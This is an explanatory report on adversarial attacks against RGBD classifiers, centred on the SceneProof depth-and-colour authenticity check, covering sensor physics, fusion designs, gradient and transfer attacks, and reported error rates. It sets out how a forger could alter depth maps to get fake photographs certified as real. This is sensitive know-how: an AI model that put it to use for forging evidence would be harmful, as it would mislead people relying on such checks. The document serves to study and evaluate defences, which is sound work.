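# Adversarial examples on depth maps and their effect on RGBD scene classifiers

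## Depth maps, RGBD classifiers and adversarial examples

An RGBD image combines a colour image (red, green, blue) with an aligned depth map, which gives the distance from the camera to the visible surface at each pixel. Cheap depth cameras have made these images common since 2010. Programs use them to recognise objects and rooms, guide robots, and judge whether a picture shows a real three-dimensional scene. Like other image classifiers, these programs are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make the model give the wrong output.

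As part of SceneProof, a test for real scenes, Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) trained a classifier in *SafetyNet* to label a photograph and depth map as fake if they came from different scenes. For example, a bedroom photograph might show a wardrobe where the depth map has an open doorway. They then searched for small changes to the depth values alone that would reverse the label. The search succeeded for some fake pairs, which the classifier then accepted as real even though the colour image was unchanged and the depth map still did not match it.

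### How a camera measures distance

Consumer depth cameras use stereo vision, structured light or time of flight, all of which Zollhöfer (2019) explains in *Commodity RGB-D Sensors*. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions. For each pixel in one picture, software looks for the pixel in the other that shows the same point of the scene, and the known geometry of the two cameras narrows this search to a single line. Each matched pixel defines a ray, and the point lies where the two rays cross. The software can't match pixels on a wall of uniform colour, so the depth map has a hole there. On a repeated pattern, it finds several equally good matches and may pick the wrong one.

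Structured light replaces one of the two cameras with a projector, which throws a known pattern, usually of infrared dots, onto the scene. The first Microsoft Kinect, from 2010, worked this way. The remaining camera measures how far each patch of the pattern has shifted sideways. Sarbolandi, Lefloch and Kolb (2015), in *Kinect Range Sensing*, give the depth as

d = b · f / m

where b is the distance between projector and camera (7.5 cm in the Kinect), f the focal length in pixels and m the shift in pixels. Since m stands in the denominator, the same fraction-of-a-pixel error costs more depth the farther away the surface is. The pattern solves the problem of the blank wall but brings faults of its own. Projector and camera stand apart, so beside the edge of an object there is often a strip that the camera covers and the projector cannot reach, and the map has no value there. Strong sunlight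 drowns the pattern. Dark surfaces absorb it, shiny ones deflect it and transparent ones bend it.

A time-of-flight camera measures how long light takes to reach a surface and come back. Horaud, Hansard and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Depth Cameras and Range Scanners Based on Time-of-Flight Technologies*, distinguish two designs. Pulsed cameras time a flash of light directly, and the depth is half the speed of light multiplied by the round-trip time. A surface one metre away returns the flash after about 6.7 nanoseconds, so one millimetre of depth corresponds to less than seven trillionths of a second. Continuous-wave cameras avoid timing a flash: they emit light whose brightness oscillates, and measure the phase difference φ between outgoing and returning light. With c for the speed of light and F for the frequency of the oscillation,

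d = c · φ / (4π · F).

The phase repeats after a full turn, so two surfaces whose distances differ by c/(2F) give the same reading at a single frequency F. The second Kinect measures at three frequencies to avoid this ambiguity. Its light source sits close to its sensor, so shadows hide much less of the scene. Sarbolandi and colleagues put the hidden area in a static scene at around 5%, against around 20% for the structured-light Kinect. But the second Kinect produces "flying pixels" at the edges of objects. One sensor pixel there collects light from both foreground and background and returns a distance between the two, where there is no surface.

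Depth maps can have holes or false values, and the same material can cause either. *Indoor Obstacle Discovery on Reflective Ground via Monocular Camera* (2024) reports that on a reflective floor, a structured-light camera left large holes and a stereo camera gave completely wrong distances. *S2P3* (2023) describes a time-of-flight sensor that almost entirely missed a semi-transparent vase and placed shiny cutlery much too far away. Glass is especially difficult because the camera may return the distance of whatever is behind it, as *MIR-Depth* (2026) notes, and that value looks like a normal reading. Researchers therefore have to measure true distances by other means. For the HAMMER dataset, *Is my Depth Ground-Truth Good Enough?* (2022) used a 3D scanner and aligned renderings as the reference for time-of-flight, stereo and active stereo cameras.

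Newer cameras still have this problem. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception*, filmed a glass lobby, a gym with mirrors and an aquarium tunnel with current commercial cameras, and found large missing regions in the raw depth maps. Lu and colleagues took their real pairs from raw Kinect captures, so the genuine examples in their training data contained the sensor's usual defects. A hole or an odd distance is therefore not in itself evidence of tampering, and the size of these ordinary errors is one natural guide to how large an alteration could pass unnoticed.

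Before a classifier can use the pair, software has to map the depth values onto the colour image, because the infrared and colour sensors sit at different points on the device. The mapping uses the known position and orientation of the two sensors. In the definition of an RGBD image, "aligned" refers to the result of this mapping.

### How a network takes in colour and depth

In most of the literature, RGBD scene classification means naming the type of room. *Dynamic Graph Neural Network with Adaptive Features Selection* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system on NYU Depth v2, the indoor dataset whose raw captures also supplied SceneProof's real pairs. With ten room categories, a network reached an average accuracy of 58.3% from colour alone and 54.6% from depth alone. Simply joining the two gave 63.5%, and the full model reached 70.4%. Depth is thus nearly as informative as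 colour for this task and provides some information that colour does not.

Fusion combines features from several sensors in one model, and it can happen at different points. In early fusion, the network receives a four-channel image of red, green, blue and depth, and its filters work on all four channels from the first layer. In late fusion, two networks process colour and depth separately, and a final network receives their joined features. The survey *RGB-D image-based Object Detection* (2019) also describes deep fusion, which mixes the streams at several layers. *Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Zheng, Demetrio and colleagues, 2023) studies a system of this third kind. The system has one 18-layer network for colour and another for depth, takes features from matching layers of both, and feeds them in sequence to a recurrent network that produces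 a single compact description.

Whether early or late fusion works better seems to depend on the data. The 2019 survey cites a driving benchmark on which they scored almost the same, 87.23% and 86.88%. Tziafas and Kasaei (2022), in *Early or Late Fusion Matters*, found a wide gap on household objects. Their network scored 83.0% with colour alone, 81.0% to 82.1% with early fusion and up to 90.0% with late fusion, so adding depth early lowered its score. They had started from a network pretrained on colour images, and their explanation is that early fusion forces the layer that reads depth to learn from scratch on too little data.

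Late fusion of this kind needs depth in a form that a colour network can take as input. The simplest way is to cut off the distances at a maximum, scale them to the range 0 to 255 and copy the result into three channels. Another encoding, HHA, fills the channels with horizontal disparity, height above the ground and the angle of the surface. A third stores the direction that the surface faces at each pixel as a colour. Using depth alone, Tziafas and Kasaei got 69.9%, 73.2% and 76.7% from these encodings, in that order. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Robust RGB-D Object Recognition* (2015) had earlier proposed a simpler colouring of depth and reported better results with it than with HHA.

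The encoding also affects what an attacker can do with a small change in depth, because it can turn that change into a large change in the network's input. If the focal length is 500 pixels and the surface is a metre away, neighbouring pixels show points about 2 mm apart. A 2 mm step in depth between them then tilts the computed surface by 45 degrees, unless the program smooths the map first.

Checking whether colour and depth agree requires more capable fusion than naming a room does. A late-fusion model might score the colour image and the depth map separately and add the scores. If two genuine pairs swap depth maps, the total score across both pairs stays the same because it is still the sum of the same four numbers. No threshold can therefore accept both genuine pairs and reject both swapped ones. To check agreement, the model needs nonlinear layers that process colour and depth together.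 Its output for a given colour image then depends on the accompanying depth map, and a depth-only attack, which leaves the colour image unchanged, tries to exploit that dependence.

### Adversarial examples as constrained optimisation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" and gave it a precise form. For an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier f and a label l that the attacker would like to see, find the smallest change r that produces the label:

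minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated the solution by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the classifier's loss, which measures how far its output is from l. For every network and sample they studied, they found a misclassified image very close to the original. Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left the network classifying about half of them correctly, whereas far fainter changes computed for that particular network made it misclassify all of them.

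Later work often turns the problem round. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, fix a set of allowed changes in advance and look for the one that does most damage:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here L is the loss, θ is the network's parameters, y is the correct label and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. In a depth-only attack, x still contains both colour and depth, but the colour part of δ must be zero.

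A perturbation budget means little unless the norm is specified. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change at any one pixel. Adding 1 mm to every pixel of a 640 by 480 depth map shifts the whole room slightly, a change of 1 mm in L-infinity and about 554 mm in L2. Moving a single pixel by 554 mm creates a spike with nearly the same L2 norm, but its L-infinity norm is 554 times as large.

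The one-step sign method comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value, keeps only the signs, and moves each value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

A depth-only version applies the step only to the depth channel. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the method's success to many small changes adding up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size w, such a step changes the output by ε · w · n. The effect grows with the number of inputs, and a depth map has hundreds of thousands, but the L-infinity norm of the change stays at ε. On handwritten digits with values from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.25 made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.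 However, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method is designed to be fast and does not search for the smallest change that would work.

Projected gradient descent repeats the step on a smaller scale. After each move of size α it projects the result, Π, back to the nearest point within the budget:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence for their conjecture that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but allowed that their search may have missed isolated worse cases.

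Both methods need the gradient, so they are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model. A black-box attacker has to work from the model's outputs alone or from another model. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples against a substitute network trained for the same task and submits them to the target. Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer between six digit classifiers and found that examples made for one model caused error rates of 2% to 87% in another. Keeping a network secret is therefore weak protection, although transfer attacks are unreliable.

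### Stored maps, deceived sensors and computed depth

The optimisation above assumes that the attacker can write any number into the depth map, which in practice means altering a stored file or intercepting the data between the camera and the classifier. Zheng and colleagues likewise point out that rearranging the scene in front of the lens cannot produce an attack that changes every pixel of an image. The attack on the bedroom picture is also digital, and is limited only by the budget and the range of values that the file format allows.

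An attacker can deceive the depth sensor by changing the light that reaches the camera, without altering the data. In *DepthFake*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues did this by projecting infrared dots onto a printed photograph of a face. The camera then works as designed but records a false depth map. The attacker needs physical access, has to deal with optics and alignment, and cannot choose each depth value freely, but checking that the file is unchanged since capture would not detect the attack.

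Some systems have no depth sensor and compute the depth map from the colour picture. The model of Tan and colleagues normally fills the holes in a measured map, but it can estimate the whole map from colour when every depth value is masked. An attacker who alters the colours may then change the depth map as well, without touching a stored distance or a sensor. A depth-only attack on such a system would have to alter the computed map before it reaches the classifier. A computed map is also poor evidence that a picture is real, because software can produce one for any picture, and Lu and colleagues counted genuine photographs with predicted depth among their fakes.

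## What the labels "real" and "fake" mean for a scene

In SceneProof, the label "real" or "fake" applies to the colour image and the depth map together, so a genuine photograph can count as fake. This follows from the test's purpose. Lu and colleagues imagine that Alice has taken a photo and wants to prove to Bob that it shows a real scene. The proof should work automatically for anyone who takes a picture, without a team of experts.

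### The argument for a matching depth map

Forensic analysts can expose a doctored photograph by checking its vanishing points, shadows or the angle of the light, but this is slow, careful work, and good software has made colour images easy to edit. Lu and colleagues therefore ask Alice to also provide a depth map, which her camera records along with the photo. A classifier then checks whether the two agree, so a forger has to produce a believable depth map that fits the picture.

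The argument that an accepted photo is real rests on four premises:

1. The classifier is accurate on honest data, meaning pairs that nobody has optimised to fool it.
2. A convincing depth map is hard to forge.
3. The system catches small adversarial changes to the depth map, the colour image or both.
4. Attackers who know the defence and design their changes to get past it still fail.

The classifier uses depth because depth is assumed to be hard to forge, but that assumption is less safe than it was in 2017. *Detecting Generated-Depth Injection Attacks on RGB-D Place Authentication* (Kawachi and Matsuura, 2026) studies attackers who generate depth from public photographs and submit it as if a sensor had measured it. This report first covers accuracy on unattacked data, because that accuracy depends on which pairs Lu and colleagues chose to call real. Later sections test the premises about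 forgery, small changes and informed attackers.

The main concern is the false-to-true error, in which the classifier accepts a fake pair as real. Bob then believes something false and has a certificate to support it. If the classifier instead rejects a genuine photo, Alice can take another.

### How the pairs got their labels

The real pairs from NYU v2 show living rooms and bedrooms. In *NYU Depth Dataset V2*, Silberman, Kohli and colleagues describe video from 464 indoor scenes in three cities, recorded at 20 to 30 frames per second. The colour and depth cameras did not fire at the same instant, so software has to pair the frames by timestamp. At 20 frames per second, the nearest depth frame can be up to 25 milliseconds from the colour frame, so the two are slightly misaligned if the camera was moving.

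Lu and colleagues made the fakes from the same kind of material in four ways:

| Pair | Label | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinect capture | Real | 141,780 | 57,542 |
| Depth map swapped in from another capture | Fake | 33,927 | 16,094 |
| Depth predicted from the colour image by a network | Fake | 53,904 | 17,026 |
| Rectangular region pasted in | Fake | 30,426 | 13,741 |
| Depth and colour misaligned by shifting or scaling | Fake | 23,523 | 10,681 |

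Most of these fakes can contain an undoctored photo, so a "fake" result means only that the depth map doesn't support the photo, not that someone altered the photo. Slight misalignment also occurs in genuine pairs, while a lot of it makes a pair fake, so the classifier has to learn a boundary that the terms "real" and "fake" don't define.

A separate test set contains kinds of image pairs that were absent from the classifier's training data. In some, every depth value is zero. In others, Lu and colleagues shrank and re-enlarged both images, or compressed them heavily. Each group has 1,449 pairs, the same number as the hand-labelled part of NYU v2, so each is probably an altered copy of that part. All of these pairs are labelled "fake".

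"Fake" is a strange label for a compressed copy that still shows a real room and has the right depth map for it. If reprocessing the files makes a scene fake, Alice could turn her own pair into a fake by sending it through a messaging app. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) avoids this problem by defining an image as real if a camera captured a physical scene, whatever processing the phone applied, and fake only if a generative model synthesised its content. This definition covers only colour photographs, so it would need an extra clause for a genuine photo paired with someone else's depth map.

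### Accuracy when nobody is attacking

On the full test set, the classifier correctly labelled 91.8% of the fakes and 97.7% of the real pairs. It accepted about 4,700 fakes and rejected about 1,300 real pairs. These figures cover the four kinds of fake it had trained on, in two types of room, filmed with one sensor model.

The 91.8% is also an average over fakes that vary widely in difficulty. A network might reject predicted depth because it lacks the holes and shadows of a Kinect map, without comparing it with the colour image. Swapped pairs are a better test of whether the network matches depth to colour, because both halves are genuine recordings. Lu and colleagues do not give separate accuracies for the four kinds. If every error fell on the swapped pairs, the classifier would have accepted 29% of them and still scored 91.8% overall.

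The real pairs in training and test add up to 199,322 video frames from fewer than 464 scenes, or more than 400 frames per scene on average, so many must be nearly identical. Lu and colleagues do not say whether they kept the test rooms out of training. If they did not, the accuracy in a new house could be lower than reported.

How much Bob should trust an accepted pair depends on what fraction of the pairs he receives are fake. Half of the test pairs are fake, and at that rate about 1 accepted pair in 13 is fake. With the same classifier, that share would fall below 1 in 1,000 if only 1% of the pairs he received were fake, and rise to 43% if 90% were.

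A forger can also try more than once. If each fake has an 8.2% chance of being accepted and the errors are independent, there is a 57% chance that at least one of ten different fakes will be accepted. The forger doesn't need gradients or any knowledge of the network to do this.

The true error rate may be higher than 8.2%. Lu and colleagues compared attacks on a random subset of 3,200 test pairs. Before any attack, their undefended network accepted 16.3% of the fakes in this subset and rejected 0.6% of the real pairs. If half of the subset was fake, random sampling would typically change the acceptance rate by less than one percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 8.2% and 16.3%. At 16.3%, the forger with ten fakes gets at least one accepted 83% of the time.

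The premise about honest data therefore holds well enough for a screening tool, but an 8% error is high for a proof. Lu and colleagues nearly concede this in their supplement. They write that a real application would need a hybrid system in which the computer picks out suspicious cases and a human makes the final decision, whereas Alice was supposed to manage without the experts.

### Match, capture and truth

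Even if a classifier made no errors, its label "real" could mean that a scene's colour and depth match, that a camera captured the scene, or that the scene is true. Colour and depth match if the shapes in the depth map fit what the colours depict. A scene is captured if a camera recorded both from physical objects in front of it. It is true if it shows what a viewer takes it to show, such as a particular person at a particular event. In a few cases, a scene meets some of these conditions but not others.

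| Case | Do colour and depth match? | Did a camera capture them? | Sensible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen that fills the frame | Usually not | Yes, but only the screen | Fake |
| Poster on a bedroom wall | Yes, though the poster looks like a mismatch | Yes | Real |
| Staged scene | Yes | Yes | Real |
| Rendering with its own depth map | Yes, exactly | No | Fake |
| Real room, unfamiliar sensor | Yes, with unfamiliar errors | Yes | Real |

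A forger might show a generated picture of a bedroom on a monitor and photograph it with a depth camera. The colours would show a bed well in front of a wall, but the depth map would show one flat surface. Radharapu and Krishna (2024), in *RealSeal*, propose depth sensors for this kind of case, for example to distinguish a politician speaking at a conference from a deepfake on a high-definition screen. The depth has to be measured, because Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, found that printed pictures and replayed videos easily fool networks that estimate depth from a single picture. They used a depth camera with its own laser to get the correct distances for their real scenes.

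Measured depth does not help distinguish a photographed screen from a real object if the screen shows something flat. A screen showing a forged letter gives a flat depth map, as a real letter would. Photographing screens and prints is also a problem for cameras that sign their depth data.

A poster is physically almost the same as a screen, but it needs the opposite label. A bedroom with a mountain landscape on the wall is a real scene, and its depth map is correctly flat where the mountains are. Yet it closely resembles a training fake, because both contain a rectangle whose contents don't belong to the surrounding room. A classifier that rejected every local disagreement would therefore also reject real bedrooms with posters. *The 3D Mirage* (2025) contains harder examples in its 468 photographs of street paintings, murals and large advertisements that appear to have depth. About 40% of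 them include real people or objects on or near the illusion, so a real person might be standing at the edge of a painted chasm.

The poster and the screen differ mostly in framing. If Alice steps closer until the landscape fills the picture, her photo will seem to show mountains, even though nothing in the room has changed. There is no obvious distance at which the label should change. It should reasonably depend on whether she offers the picture as evidence of a bedroom or of a mountain range. The colours and distances in the image don't record that.

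Staged scenes are simpler because a depth camera measures an actor in a mask as accurately as it would measure the person portrayed, so the image and depth map match and the capture is genuine. Radharapu and Krishna list body doubles and masks of famous people among the ways to defeat their system, but treat the problem as out of scope. Excluding it seems right for SceneProof too, as long as nobody tells Bob the photo is "true".

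The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes a standard for signed records of a file's history, also distinguishes between whether a file has been modified and whether its claims are true. In its explainer, Alice sends Bob a video containing alarming allegations. Bob checks that nobody has modified the video since a trusted program signed it, and learns which organisation published it. He must still judge whether the allegations are true, because C2PA says that provenance information alone cannot establish this.

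Renderings are the hardest case for a test that checks whether colour and depth match. Sintel is an animated film made with the 3D program Blender, which also supplied the depth values, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *MPI Sintel Depth Training Data*. Blender computes colour and depth from the same model, without a camera, so they agree better than any sensor's output would. To reject such a pair, a classifier has to use something other than mismatch, perhaps the look of the animation or the absence of sensor noise.

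But a classifier that detects fakes by the absence of familiar noise will also reject real pictures from unfamiliar cameras. Detectors of AI-generated photographs, which use only colour, have this problem. In *Deepfakes*, Keuper and Keuper (2025) criticise researchers who study fake images for not defining "real" and for repeatedly taking their real examples from a few old collections. In a small trial, they found that one detector recognised about 88% of iPhone photographs from the web as real but none of their raw photographs from an iPhone 15 Pro. Von Stryk and Keuper tested twelve detectors on 9,115 smartphone photos, after setting the detectors' thresholds using recent AI images, and found that the detectors wrongly labelled 17% to 91% of the photos as fake. Those photos came mostly from older phones, so new camera software cannot fully explain the errors. SceneProof's real class is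 narrower than any of these collections.

### Photographs labelled as renderings

SceneProof's unfamiliar test data happen to include a check on this. They contain 54 pairs from Sintel and 30 from the Middlebury stereo dataset, and Lu and colleagues wrote that both sets should count as fake because they are renderings. This is correct for Sintel, but the Middlebury pictures are photographs.

Scharstein, Hirschmüller and colleagues (2014) made the datasets described in *High-Resolution Stereo Datasets with Subpixel-Accurate Ground Truth* by photographing static indoor scenes under several lighting conditions, with two Canon cameras placed 14 to 40 cm apart on a rail. They measured depth with structured light, projecting series of black-and-white patterns from 4 to 18 positions so that they could match points between the two cameras very precisely. The only renderings in the paper are illustrations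 of a finished depth map. Nesic, Westling and colleagues (2014), in *2014 Stereo datasets with ground truth*, list 33 such datasets, with names like Piano, Couch and Motorcycle.

The Middlebury pairs are real under Lu and colleagues' own description of a real image as an image of a real scene. Their supplement also lists a "synthetic dataset" and a "stereo dataset" separately. The pairs would not count as real if the word meant the untouched output of a single depth camera. The photographs and the depth measurements come from separate exposures, and in some scenes the Middlebury team removed faulty surfaces by hand. For the motorcycle, the team painted the shiny parts with clay after taking the ordinary photographs, so that the projected patterns would show up. However, Lu and colleagues give a different reason for excluding the pairs.

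The classifier called 24.0% of the Middlebury data fake. The paper labels all of this data fake, so it counts the other 76.0% as errors. With the correct label, "real", the classifier was right about that 76.0%, and the 24.0% are false rejections, about ten times the rate for Kinect rooms. The sample has only 30 pictures, and 24.0% of 30 is not a whole number, so the evaluation may have used several crops of each picture.

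The mistake also makes the complete system look worse than it was. Lu and colleagues report that, with the added detector, an average of 17.3% of unfamiliar fakes get through. That average weights the five kinds of unfamiliar data equally, and without Middlebury it falls to about 11.7%.

The classifier accepted 76.0% of the Middlebury data and 72.4% of the Sintel data. A network that had only memorised the look of Kinect data should have rejected nearly all of both, so the classifier had learned something that carries over to other sources. But it accepted Middlebury's photographed rooms and Sintel's animated film at similar rates, which gives no sign that it could tell whether a scene was captured by a camera. With so few pairs, the test could easily have missed a true difference of ten points.

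The detector most likely responded to the kinds of mismatch in its training data and accepted pairs that showed none, while unfamiliar data raised its error rate. That would make it a rough test of whether a photo and depth map match. A forger with a 3D model of a room could then render both together, and the pair would have a good chance of being accepted without any adversarial change.

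## Changing the label by altering depth alone

If a forger has no 3D model to render and pairs a bedroom photograph with another room's depth map, the classifier will usually reject the pair. In a depth-only attack, the forger looks for a small change to the depth values that makes the classifier accept the pair.

### The search with colour held fixed

Let c be the colour image, d the depth map, with n pixels scaled to run from 0 to 1, and s(c, d) the classifier's score, where a positive score means "real". The forger's problem is then to

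maximise s(c, d + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and d + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

The attack succeeds if the score rises above zero. To get a genuine pair rejected, the attacker minimises the score over the same set. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, define the attack for any number of sensors. Each sensor has its own change and budget, and the change is zero for every sensor the attacker leaves alone.

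With the colour c fixed, the forger can change only one of every four numbers in the RGBD image, but that can be enough to change the label. The score now depends only on the depth map, and the decision boundary divides the possible depth maps for this photograph into accepted and rejected ones. If the forger swapped in the wrong map, the photograph's own map is very probably an acceptable one, because the classifier accepts 97.7% of genuine pairs. If someone gradually blends the swapped map into the original, the score goes from below zero to above it while the colour stays the same, so the score must respond to depth somewhere along the way.

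The gradient turns this response into a direction. Write g for the gradient of the score with respect to the depth values. For a small change,

s(c, d + δ) ≈ s(c, d) + g · δ.

If ε limits the change at each pixel, the forger does best with the one-step sign method, and the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values in g, written ‖g‖₁. To this approximation, the pair crosses the boundary when

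ε · ‖g‖₁ > −s(c, d).

An attack that alters only depth does not use the gradient with respect to colour. Software for training networks computes the colour and depth gradients together, so the attacker discards the colour gradient.

A linear approximation of the network is good only near the starting point, so practical attacks usually take many small steps, as projected gradient descent does. DeepFool, one of the methods that Lu and colleagues describe, moves the input to the nearest point on the linear approximation's decision boundary, then repeats this with a new approximation until the label changes.

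The blending argument shows only that some change to the depth map leads to acceptance, and that change could be as large as moving a wall by metres. To explain why much smaller changes also work, Lu and colleagues conjecture that the space of possible inputs contains pockets with few or no training examples. The network's internal values can become very large there because training did not constrain them. Ordinary data almost never fall into these pockets, so they hardly affect accuracy on such data, but a gradient search can find one close to an ordinary input. The idea fits depth-only attacks well because, for any one photograph, the training data can contain only a tiny fraction of the depth maps that an attacker could supply.

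### A toy linear example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the depth values plus a constant,

s = a + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ,

where a includes everything that the colour image contributes. The depth map has 224 by 224 pixels, so n is 50,176. The weights have an average absolute value of 0.01, and the fake pair starts with a score of −1. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts this score into a probability of 27% that the pair is real.

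The forger changes every depth value by 0.004, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each pixel then raises the score by only 0.00004 on average, but together they raise it by

50,176 × 0.01 × 0.004 ≈ 2.

The new score is about +1, so the classifier now assigns the pair a 73% probability of being real. A change of 0.004 is about one step in an image file with 256 levels.

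The attack works because the forger chooses the direction in which to change each pixel. If every weight has size 0.01 and the forger instead moves each pixel up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.009, which is 1/224 of the change produced by chosen directions. Random sensor noise of the same size would therefore almost never reverse the label.

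The more firmly the classifier rejects a pair, the more the forger must change the depth map. From a score of −5, or a 0.7% probability of being real, reaching the boundary takes a change of about 0.01 per pixel. Holes in the map also limit the forger if the file stores them as zeros, because those values cannot go any lower. If a fifth of the pixels are holes and half of those have negative weights, the shift falls from 2 to 1.8, which still moves the pair across the boundary.

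### Attacks on the undefended SceneProof classifier

SceneProof's classifier is a VGG19, a convolutional network with 19 layers. Lu and colleagues attacked it on the subset of 3,200 test pairs, first without any detector to reject altered inputs. In the white-box attack, they computed the changes from the classifier's own gradient. In the transfer attacks, they computed them on a substitute, either a VGG19 or a ResNet, another common image network. Some substitutes had been trained further on adversarial examples or had a detector attached.

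| Attack | Fakes accepted | Real pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 0.6% |
| Gradient attack on the network itself | 32.8% | 55.3% |
| Transfer from VGG19, one-step sign method | 30.6% | 2.8% |
| Transfer from ResNet, gradient descent | 28.9% | 36.7% |
| Transfer from ResNet, one-step sign method | 22.2% | 29.1% |
| Transfer from VGG19 retrained on adversarial examples | 20.0% | 3.1% |
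| Transfer from VGG19 with a detector | 16.3% | 0.6% |
| Transfer from ResNet retrained on adversarial examples | 15.6% | 40.3% |
| Transfer from ResNet with a detector | 23.8% | 29.7% |

The gradient attack doubled the rate of false-to-true errors, from 16.3% to 32.8%. If the network still accepted the fakes it had accepted before, the attack reversed about one in five of its correct rejections. This is a modest success rate for a white-box attack, but a forger with a copy of the network can do better by testing altered pairs privately and submitting only one that passes. At 32.8%, finding one takes about three attempts on average, provided any convincing fake will do. Getting one particular photograph accepted is harder, though trying different starting depth maps may help.

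The one-step transfer from another VGG19 got 30.6% of the fakes accepted, nearly as many as the gradient attack, without access to the target's gradients. Other transfers achieved little. The perturbations computed on the VGG19 with a detector changed neither error rate, and one of the ResNet attacks slightly reduced the number of accepted fakes. Lu and colleagues do not give the perturbation budget for these attacks, so the differences could come from the size of the perturbations as well as the choice of substitute.

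True-to-false errors rose from 0.6% to 55.3% under the gradient attack. These errors do not help a forger, but someone who could alter Alice's depth map before Bob checked it could use them to discredit a genuine photograph, and the photograph would show no sign of interference.

### Why a fake was harder to pass off as real

The gradient attack reversed about 55% of the correct acceptances but only 20% of the correct rejections. Lu and colleagues remark that changing a label from fake to real is harder, but they don't give a reason.

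One likely reason is that a pair is real only if the depth map fits the photograph everywhere, whereas a single bad region makes it fake. Some of the training fakes differed from genuine pairs only by a pasted rectangle, so training encouraged the network to treat a local mismatch as decisive. An attacker can therefore get a genuine pair rejected by creating a sign of mismatch wherever that is easiest. To get a fake accepted, the attacker has to suppress all the signs that the network responds to, within the same budget. In the bedroom example, these would include the edges of a wardrobe in the photograph and of an open doorway in the depth map.

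The toy example has no such asymmetry because its model is linear. The same budget moves the score equally far up or down, so any difference must come from how far the pairs start from the boundary. Starting distance could be part of the explanation here too, because SceneProof's fakes vary widely. A pair with slightly shifted depth is almost genuine, so a small change may be enough to get it accepted. A photograph paired with a different room's depth map probably starts much farther from the boundary.

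Neither explanation fits the transfer attacks from VGG19 substitutes well. The one-step attack raised the acceptance of fakes by 14.3 percentage points but the rejection of real pairs by only 2.2, so fake-to-real was the easier direction, whereas it was the harder one under the direct gradient attack. Strict requirements for the "real" label can't explain this reversal on their own, so the asymmetry may depend on the attack as much as on the classifier.

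### A second set of results that does not agree

Lu and colleagues also report an attack on the whole test split. It lowered the classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 33.1% on fakes and from 97.7% to 15.3% on real pairs.

| Test data | Fakes accepted, before → after | Real pairs rejected, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Subset of 3,200 pairs, gradient attack | 16.3% → 32.8% | 0.6% → 55.3% |
| Whole test split | 8.2% → 66.9% | 2.3% → 84.7% |

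The attack on the whole split got twice as many fakes accepted, even though the classifier started with half the error rate. The subset was drawn at random from that split, and sampling error can't plausibly explain the gap of 34 percentage points. Different attack methods or larger budgets might explain it, but Lu and colleagues do not reconcile the results, and an average of the two would not describe either experiment.

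The choice of table greatly changes the share of fakes among the pairs Bob accepts. Suppose that half of the pairs he receives are fake, that forgers attack every fake, and that nobody interferes with the real ones. The share is then about one in four using the subset's figures and about two in five using the whole split's. Either rate is high enough to show that the undefended classifier does not satisfy the premise about small adversarial changes.

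It is also unclear whether these results come from attacks on depth alone. That restriction appears in the caption to a figure of successful attacks, which shows the photograph, the original and altered depth maps, and the difference between the two maps. The figure includes attacks that flipped the undefended classifier's label in each direction, so depth-only attacks certainly succeeded on some pairs. However, neither table mentions the restriction, and elsewhere the paper says the system should detect "adversarial manipulations of depth or image or both".

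If the attacks in the tables changed only depth, the error rates measure depth-only attacks directly. If they also changed colour, the rates are better read as upper limits for depth-only attacks, because an attacker who may change both images can leave the colour alone. With the same depth budget, an ideal search over both would therefore do at least as well as one over depth alone.

### Depth-only attacks on other models

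Later papers state the restriction clearly, but most concern models that detect objects or track a camera. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) attacked a detector of cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The detector uses late fusion to combine three inputs from the KITTI driving dataset: a colour image, a sparse depth map from LiDAR (which measures distance with laser light), and a depth map computed from a stereo pair.

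Yang and colleagues ran ten steps of projected gradient descent on one input at a time and left the other two unchanged. They scored the detector by average precision, which ranges from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds more of the objects and produces fewer false alarms.

| Input attacked | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 81.5 | 87.7 |
| Colour image | 14.3 | 10.7 | 12.3 |
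| LiDAR depth map | 1.58 | 11.1 | 8.82 |
| Stereo depth map | 3.57 | 4.64 | 7.23 |

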